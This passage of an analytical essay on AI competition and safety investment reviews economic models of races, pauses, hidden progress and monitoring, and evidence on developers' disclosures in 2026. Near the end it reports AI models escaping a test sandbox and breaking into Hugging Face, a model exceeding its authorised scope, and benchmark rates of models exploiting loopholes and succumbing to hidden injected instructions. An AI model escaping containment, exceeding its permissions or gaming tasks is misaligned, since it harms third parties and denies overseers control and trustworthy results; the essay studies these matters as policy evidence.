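Competition can raise safety investment when companies lose money from the accidents they are responsible for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several companies that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training reduces these losses, which lets the agency sell more and take business from its rivals.

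Agencies therefore invest more than they would to maximise their joint profits. Suppose their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents. Tsoy's formulas then give a safety level 15 percent above the joint optimum with two agencies and 53 percent above it with five. But each agency sells less when there are more of them, so it gains less from safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers the level each chooses by about 17 percent, even though that level is further above the joint optimum.

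The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every agency, but it captures only part of the benefit when it negotiates its fees. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little even by the industry's own standard. Frontier developers are more like the provider than the travel agencies, so this half of the result is more relevant to Alder and Birch.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that no company can use AI to drive the others out of business. It covers ordinary errors in a market that stays shared, where a company wins customers by being careful. In the race models, a careful company falls behind, while everyone benefits from its care. A developer could face both situations at once and invest heavily in stopping its chatbot from insulting people while neglecting dangers that no customer would notice in time.

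Sharing the prize can also make companies wait for each other. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies deploy a risky AI system. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But if a company can learn from a rival's experience, it may hold back and let the rival take the risk. Fewer companies then enter than would maximise their joint profits. Such a delay wouldn't show that a company was investing in safety, since it might be waiting for someone else to find the problems.

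### Who holds the AI market now?

By the most obvious measures, no one has taken all of the AI market. Data published in 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI show that the lead in capability changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A small lead has therefore not been enough to settle the competition permanently.

Revenue is divided too. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources, are unaudited, and project recent sales over a whole year. Even if they are off by a third, at least two developers have very large businesses, and customers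 can switch between them.

Models that anyone can download further limit what a leader can charge. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own downloadable model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap is clear, though index points don't translate directly into months of lead. But for many tasks, a free model that is somewhat behind the best may be good enough.

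An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argues that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new methods, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors too. AI products also have few network effects, the advantages of having many users that help the first company in some markets keep its position.

Under the race model, the same facts look less reassuring. If the lead changes hands every few weeks, the developers are close in capability, and they know it because they release their systems. Public information is most dangerous under these conditions if a small lead is decisive. Frequent changes in the lead are reassuring only to the extent that they also show that leads do not last.

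Knowledge that leaks between laboratories may help more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule. None can get ahead, and each bears all the added danger from its research because that research advances everyone. Real leaks and releases are partial and late, and every week of delay gives the laboratory that made the discovery a reason to hurry.

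### How a short lead could become decisive

The main argument against the market staying shared is that AI systems can speed up AI research. A developer with a slightly better system could use it to build the next one sooner and pull further ahead. Leads that lasted only weeks when people did the research might then be enough to leave rivals far behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes a growth path that shows how this could happen. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. For the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. If Alder is always one month ahead of Birch on this path, then six months in, Alder's capability is 0.10 and Birch's is 0.08. When Alder reaches 1, Birch is at 0.75.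 Alder's lead is still one month, and Birch's research has accelerated just as Alder's did, but the gap in capability is about twelve times as wide.

A one-month lead would be decisive only if Alder could use it to stop Birch from reaching the same point four weeks later, for example by taking Birch's customers, buying up scarce computing power or interfering with Birch's systems. In the model, the first laboratory to arrive is not certain to win. In the basic case, a laboratory a full year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

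By late 2026, developers reported that AI was doing more of their research. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

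Outside evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the newest models are close to that trend. If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, one might expect the index to rise faster over time, though harder research problems could be offsetting the speedup.

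The developers' reports also come from more than one company. If several companies automate research at about the same time, research will speed up without necessarily putting one ahead. But the example of Alder and Birch shows that even equal acceleration can widen the capability gap between companies only a month apart. The evidence from 2026 is therefore compatible with both a market that stays shared and one that a single developer eventually takes.

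### The race that developers believe they are in

Market shares in 2026 affect a developer's safety investment only by changing what the developer expects to gain or lose later. So an executive who expects the current market to lead to a single decisive contest will not be reassured by strong sales today.

Even when the market will probably be shared, a small chance of a decisive advantage can raise the disaster risk substantially. Suppose Alder and Birch expect the loser in an ordinary market to earn 60 percent as much as the winner. Enmity is then 0.4, and with μ = 2, infinite decisiveness and public information, the disaster risk is 0.19. Now suppose they also see a 10 percent chance that winning will instead bring a lasting advantage worth ten times as much, with nothing for the loser. The winner expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the loser expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Enmity rises to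 1 − 0.54/1.9 = 0.72, and the disaster risk rises to 0.32.

This simplifies by treating the ordinary market and the decisive advantage as prizes in the same race. A company might instead be careful with today's products and take risks only on the system it thinks will bring the decisive advantage. Its record in the shared market would then be weak evidence of what it would do later.

States may fear defeat even more than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. In the race model, officials who regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster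 have an enmity of 1, regardless of how many companies sell AI.

Beliefs about the prize are also private. Birch can look up Alder's prices and test its products, but it cannot see how likely Alder's managers consider a decisive lead. If Birch estimated their enmity from the ordinary market in the example, it would get 0.4 instead of 0.72 and expect Alder to be more careful than it is.

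## What happens when developers can hide their progress as the race goes on?

Birch may misjudge Alder's motives when a race begins, but if the race lasts for years, Birch can watch what Alder does and respond. In the earlier race models, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can slow down, see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

Two chief executives described this kind of conditional restraint at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from that exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when developers would stop voluntarily.

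### A stop that everyone can see

In one model, two developers advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. A developer's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

Suppose a developer's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 0.5, while its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already, starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

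If Birch has already stopped, Alder gains 0.5 by continuing and risks everything at the current hazard, so it stops when the hazard reaches 0.5, after 2.3 units of time. If both are still racing at that point and Alder stops, Birch sees this, has nothing to gain from racing on alone, and stops too. Alder therefore knows that stopping will end the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each developer immediately sees the other stop, the frontier does not pass this point in any equilibrium.

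Stopping earlier would not end the race, because Birch would carry on alone until the hazard reached 0.5. But when both advance together, each developer's profits grow at only 0.25, so both would be better off if they stopped when the hazard reached 0.25. That would be after 0.56 units of time, with a 12 percent chance of disaster. Because the developers can see each other's moves, they do eventually stop, but by then the chance of disaster is 53 percent.

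The race goes further when small leads matter more. In another version of the model, developers divide a market according to their relative capability, and the sensitivity of their shares to that capability has much the same effect as decisiveness. If a developer's own progress adds 0.3 to its profit growth, apart from any change in share, evenly matched developers may race until the hazard reaches 0.3 plus half the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 1 to 2 raises that limit from 0.8 to 1.3. When shares are very sensitive, one developer may instead stop early and accept second place, and the other then stops before the limit.

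### Late news and a war of attrition

A developer may not notice at once that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay between Alder stopping and Birch finding out. When Birch does find out, it learns that Alder has stopped, but not when. Before that, Birch cannot tell whether Alder is still racing.

In the numerical example, the hazard stays at 1, so a race that neither developer stops lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. The discount rate is 0.1, and profits respond to progress as before. The table gives a developer's expected payoff per unit of current profit. If both developers stopped immediately, each would get 10.

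| Average delay before the rival notices | Stop first | Stop second, on noticing the other's stop | Neither ever stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 20, disaster would almost certainly happen before Birch noticed that Alder had stopped. Alder does slightly better by continuing to race, and so does Birch, so both can keep racing indefinitely. They could also both stop at a date they both expected, but nothing ensures that they would.

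The endless race stops being an equilibrium once the average delay is below 15, which is 15 times the average wait for disaster. The threshold is this high because survival is worth so much more than racing in this example that even a small chance of Birch noticing in time justifies stopping. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.6, the threshold is only 2.3, compared with an average wait for disaster of 1.7.

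With faster news, every equilibrium ends the race eventually, but each developer would rather stop second. While it waits to notice the other's stop, it gains capability on a rival that is standing still. Both may therefore hold out, each hoping that the other will give up first. Economists call this a war of attrition. (A promise to pause if everyone else does is cheap talk here, because a developer that planned to stop second would make it too.)

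Holding out lowers a developer's payoff because the hazard remains while both developers race. In the example, each unit of time they race together initially lowers a developer's payoff by 7.5. With an average delay of 0.1, stopping second is worth only 0.63 more than stopping first, so waiting less than a tenth of a unit cancels that advantage. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay when news is fast enough.

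### A rival that might never stop

These results assume that each developer knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a developer will never stop, whatever its rival does. In that case, stopping shows that a developer is not committed to racing. Stopping is also risky, because the developer freezes its own capability before it knows whether its rival will stop too.

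With the numbers in the table and an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks the other is to be rational.

- **Below about 9 percent**, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- **Between about 9 and 17 percent**, two rational developers may both stop immediately or both race for ever. Each is willing to stop if it expects the other to stop at the same time, but neither will go first.
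- **Above about 17 percent**, going first can pay. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational developers race for ever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because disaster is so close in the example that a modest chance of avoiding it is worth a lot.

Faster news can make restraint harder when trust is low. Suppose each developer puts the chance that the other is rational at 8.3 percent. If the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3, they can still coordinate on stopping together. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each would rather keep racing and check that the other has stopped, so the plan collapses and every equilibrium is an endless race. A developer will risk stopping first only if the delay is below about 0.56, because the other's response then comes quickly enough to justify the risk. A partial improvement in monitoring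 could therefore prevent developers from stopping together without making either willing to stop first.

The basic model also assumes that a stop is permanent. If developers could resume, each might keep racing for fear that the other's stop would not last. But the threat of resuming could also let developers stop earlier than the basic model allows. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to later work.

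If systems remain dangerous after development stops, a developer has to live with the existing risk either way, so it stops only when the extra risk from going further outweighs the extra profit. With the growing hazard in the first example, the extra risk is never large enough, and developers would race for ever even if their progress were perfectly visible. A high but steady hazard gives them no reason to stop, because they have little left to protect.

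### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets developers slow down, pause and resume. Each of two developers chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. The threshold stands for the capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. If D is the distance of the more capable developer above it, the hazard is

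0 when D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

The constant λ₀ is the jump in danger at the threshold. The function φ starts at 0 and never falls as D grows, and its slope never increases. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a system above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both developers always race at speed 1. In the other, which they call pacing, developers who are tied at the threshold advance at speed g and so face no risk. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait.

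A simplified case with φ = 0 shows when each pattern is an equilibrium. Here g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. A developer's profits grow by 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrink by 1 for each unit of its rival's, again as continuous rates. The payoffs below are per unit of current profit, with both developers starting level at the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both keep pace with safety | Equilibrium patterns |
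|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The boundaries are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. When both developers slow from 1 to 0.5, each loses 1 in payoff because it makes half a unit less progress, but gains back 0.5 because its rival does too. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 0.5. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses the full 1, so slowing alone is worthwhile only above a hazard of 1. Between the two boundaries, whether each developer slows depends on whether the other does.

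In general, with profit growth α from a developer's own progress and a loss β from its rival's, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the hazard changes with D, the relevant hazard is the constant one that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The result covers strategies that depend only on current positions. Fudenberg and Koh show that when developers can also respond to past conduct, the threat of racing for ever after any departure from pacing can sustain pacing too.

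Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because developers give up less speed to stay safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, developers that could previously only race can now sustain pacing, and at a hazard of 0.9, the racing pattern is no longer an equilibrium.

### When level developers pause, and when leaders don't

If two tied developers are above the threshold, they may pause until safety catches up. In the middle case, with a hazard of 0.9, they pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 above it, and the pause lasts up to 0.12 units of time. Further above the threshold, they would have to wait too long with profits frozen and the danger continuing, so both race on. Developers racing at full speed from the threshold would pass that point of no return in 0.12 units of time.

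Another difficulty for a developer that is ahead is that the value of slowing down can depend on what its rival does after catching up. Suppose Alder is at the safety threshold and leads Birch by 0.1. If Alder races, it gets 0.345 for each unit of current profit. If it slows to the pace of safety, Birch catches up after 0.2 units of time. Alder gets 0.370 if Birch then slows too, but only 0.340 if Birch keeps racing.

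The longer Birch takes to catch up with Alder, the later the benefits of joint restraint arrive. In this case, if Alder's lead is more than about 0.29, it prefers to keep racing even if Birch would slow down after catching up. With a hazard of 1.2, Alder would slow down whatever its lead.

### Models the rival has not seen

So far, each developer sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a developer keeps each new system internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that only deployment reveals the system, earns profits and creates danger. Birch then sees each of Alder's advances only after that delay.

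Suppose both have been keeping pace and Alder secretly accelerates. Birch notices nothing until the first of the faster systems appears. It then races too, but Alder has built a lead and keeps it. With a deployment lag of L, that lead is (1 − g)L. For the simplified case with a hazard of 0.9, Alder's payoff from cheating is

0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L),

compared with 0.40 from keeping pace. Cheating is worth 0.38 when L is 0.3, and 0.41 when L is 1. The developers can sustain pacing only if L is no more than about 0.61, a little over half the average wait for disaster in a race above the threshold. At that lag, a cheat would begin the open race with a lead of 0.30, which would make its profits about 36 percent higher than if its rival were level.

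Hidden progress changes the outcome only when the hazard is between the lower and upper boundaries. Below the lower boundary, developers won't keep pace even if the lag is very short. Above the upper boundary, they can keep pace however long the lag is, because each of them values avoiding the danger more than racing ahead.

In the middle region, developers could benefit from revealing their internal progress, because if the lag is too long, both race and get 0.345 instead of 0.40. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company) could shorten the lag. They give METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, as an example. Both developers would need to take part. If only Alder admitted evaluators, Birch could still race in secret, and Alder would have no reason to trust Birch's apparent restraint.

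The model understates one danger of hidden systems by assuming that they cause no harm before deployment. A real system might escape its developer's control during training or internal use, and a secret race would then be dangerous from the start. This risk could make cheating less attractive, but a disaster could also come before Birch knew there was a race.

### A lag that matters more over time

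A response time that is short enough today may be too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. This source disappears as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly breaks the pause needs 12 months to catch up.

The countries keep doubling their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster to the level where development stopped. If it starts 24 months into the pause, it catches up in only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader much less time to discover the breach and respond.

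Countries can compensate by monitoring more intensively, but this costs money. In Gan's example, deterring a breach costs more than either country gains from the pause once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040.

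The figures in months come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they don't forecast how long a real pause could last. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors. Whatever the exact figures, if a pause limits what developers do with their chips but lets them buy more, a developer who secretly breaks it can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted.

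### What a pause reveals

A visible pause shows that a developer has slowed the work others can see, but not that it has invested in safety. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a choice about safety work. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is enough to remove the danger, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the developers do. If developers had to pay to raise the threshold, each might leave the expense to the other.

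In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety. If it paused, it could use that half to serve customers and leave safety at 5 percent. From outside, this would look the same as a pause in which the laboratory moved that half to safety research.

The pause would still do some good in this model, because safety knowledge accumulates at half the normal rate even without dedicated computing power. Verified safety research by both countries would do more, extending the limit on the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months in the example. But inspectors would have to check how the countries used their computing power as well as whether they had stopped training more capable systems.

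If rivals can see only released products, a pause in releases may not show that a developer has slowed. Suppose Alder releases nothing for six months. It may have moved its researchers to safety work, had a failed training run, or built a much stronger system and kept it secret. Birch might race because it fears the last possibility, even if Alder had held back. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to let someone check its internal systems, since a check can keep rivals from mistaking its restraint for secrecy.

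Developers cannot be relied on to announce hidden progress voluntarily. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage research race in which a firm that completes the first stage can keep its success secret. Firms may disclose an early success, but after a certain date none does. From then on, a rival learns nothing more from a firm's continued silence about whether that firm has succeeded. The model is not about AI, but an unreleased AI system that helps build the next one would be a similar intermediate success.

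With more than two developers, one slowing down may not lead the others to do the same. When every stop is immediately visible, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of developers, because each can count on the others to stop in turn. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories instead commit to a fixed level of research. With two laboratories, if one commits to slightly less, the other slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below those levels, the others speed up.

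### Why openness helps here and can hurt in a one-off race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the finding from one-off races that knowing too much about a rival's progress can raise the disaster risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's continuing races, faster news often makes restraint easier to sustain. Both findings can hold because developers in the two kinds of race learn different things and can respond in different ways.

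In a one-off race, rivals who can see each other's capabilities know when they are close, which can tempt both to cut safety. Neither can respond to the other's cut because both have already chosen. In a continuing race where progress is public, if one developer, Alder, accelerates, its rival Birch can see this and do the same. Alder then gains only the lead it can build before Birch responds, so it has less reason to accelerate.

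A wide gap between developers can therefore either increase or reduce safety. In the one-off model, it lets the leader invest more in safety and still win. In the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers who are level can keep pace with safety, but one that is far enough ahead keeps racing because it would have to wait too long for its rival to catch up.

Conditional restraint also requires that a rival can respond before it is too late. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models has a finish line or a prize that one developer takes for good. Both developers keep earning profits until a disaster, so one that cheats always has something to lose when its rival responds. If Alder could win a permanent, decisive lead before Birch noticed that it had accelerated, Birch's threat to race would not deter Alder. In Gan's example, a pause between equally capable countries holds only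 if a secret programme would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to become decisive. If a smaller lead would be decisive, the countries are effectively in a one-off race.

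## What do AI developers reveal about safety in practice?

AI developers publish a great deal about safety but very little about how much they invest in it. Safety investment, written s in the race models, consists of inputs such as staff, computing power and time spent on testing. Developers mostly publish outputs, such as test results and incident reports, and promises about what they will do later. Outputs and promises are evidence about s, but both can look good for reasons other than high investment.

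### Who publishes figures for staff, computing power and time?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, assessed nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, it asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in teams devoted mainly to safety research. Five companies returned the survey. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes.

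If unravelling worked here, the company with the largest safety team would publish the team's size first and the others would follow. Instead, the only figure comes from a developer with a D− overall. Companies may hold back because nobody agrees on who counts as a safety researcher, since the same engineer can make a model both safer and more useful. Competition is another possible reason. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But rivals would learn much less from a headcount than from those details, so competition doesn't fully explain why the large developers keep their headcounts private.

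OpenAI has given one figure for the computing power it uses on safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a monitoring system the company introduced in August adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the total for that work (0.2/1.2). The company-wide share depends on how much work the system covers, and at first it covered only the riskiest. If that work used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would have added 5 percent to the company's total. Even a complete figure would measure effort rather than results, because an inefficient monitor uses more computing power than an efficient one.

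Information about testing time is just as limited. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5.5 was more than two weeks. The next option in the survey was more than three weeks. This answer doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff spent testing the model.

The largest sum in the survey responses is a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI. The foundation will divide the money between health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research, and plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Like the safety institute Alder endowed in the earlier example, this money may do a lot of good without committing OpenAI to any level of s for its next system.

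### What grades and test results measure

To produce the index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. One of the seven was Robert Trager, who built the race model with Emery-Xu and Park. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

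| Developer | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
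| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

These grades partly reward openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one for whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. A careful but secretive developer would therefore score badly and look the same as a careless one in the index. Marking developers down for silence may be right if silent developers really are less careful, but it means the grades can't be used to test whether they are.

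Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced systems under control, is the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers also concluded that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to their companies' safety practice.

Outside tests of released models avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a company chooses to say. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited a loophole instead of doing its task 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best at resisting instructions that attackers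 had hidden in the content a model was reading. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia.

A low cheating rate could reflect a large safety investment, but even a company that cared only about sales would have a reason to reduce cheating, because customers want an AI agent that does the job instead of faking it. The results also provide little evidence about dangers that appear only inside a company, before release. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though it has also tested safeguards for OpenAI and developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia.

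### Reading promises and pauses as signals

Several episodes from 2026 look like attempts to show restraint or care. How informative they are depends on whether anyone could check them and whether a careless developer could have done the same while giving up little. The last two columns of the table are interpretations, because no developer has published what it gave up by taking these actions.

| Episode | Who could check it | Cost to the developer | What a careless developer would lose by copying it |
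|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge to pause | Anyone could read it, but Anthropic judged when it applied | None until it applied | Little, because it could rewrite the pledge |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Mainly OpenAI's staff | Two weeks of some training | The same two weeks, or almost nothing if it lied |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Everyone could see that no release came, but not why | Sales, and perhaps its place in the market | The same sales, if the product was fit to sell |
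| Anthropic's access for METR | METR | Staff time, and the risk of leaks and bad findings | Control over what the public learned |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four assessors, within agreed limits | The same kinds of cost, but with more control | Less, because it could restrict the access |
| Signing the White House accord | Nobody at the time of signing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under this condition, Anthropic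 behaves much like the leader in the race model with public information, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

Anthropic's original pledge constrained the company only as much as the penalty for abandoning it, and that penalty seems to have been small. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index urged Anthropic to reverse the change but still ranked it first. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, so Anthropic did not stand out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

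The change doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful. If the company had concluded that it would never pause alone, saying so was more honest. It may also have had a legal reason for the change. Laws that make promises more reliable can also lead companies to promise less, and in January 2026 California began penalising large developers for false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

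The policies that replaced the old pledges are hard to test. By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that neither had committed to doing so first. They also had not defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

### Pauses that outsiders could not see

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement-learning training, which rewards a model for desired results, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Constantin traces the decision to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Then Astra, a model that was unreleased at the time, did so well in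 internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk.

If the pause happened as described, OpenAI lost training time in a competitive market. But a careless developer would also have had to repair its systems after such a breach, so it might have paused too. The need for a pause could even be a sign that OpenAI had invested too little in safety, since a developer with better safeguards would have had less to repair. OpenAI also continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, which would have made the pause less of a setback.

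At the time, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. A rival could have read this as confidence in its safeguards or as unwillingness to fall behind. By the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Whatever the reason for the change, its earlier statement was a poor guide to what it would do.

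Holding back a finished product is easier for outsiders to see. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards, and gave this as an example of pacing its releases.

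OpenAI probably gave up some revenue, so the decision is better evidence than a statement alone. But the company may have been trying to protect its customers' trust and avoid lawsuits as much as to prevent a disaster. Even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might not want to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, because it is a faulty product. The delay also seems to have been short, since Gray Swan's December results already included GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can also keep a model from customers while its own employees use it.

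### Letting evaluators in

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, neither of which one company can deliver alone. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day.

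At that point the two pledges were equally easy to make. They became more informative when the companies set out the terms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter that, within a week of the pledges, set conditions for embedded evaluators. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh use as their example. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main accounts of the terms are Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation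 is suing OpenAI, which the article discloses.) The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Information it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
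| Conversations with staff | Staff can share other information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

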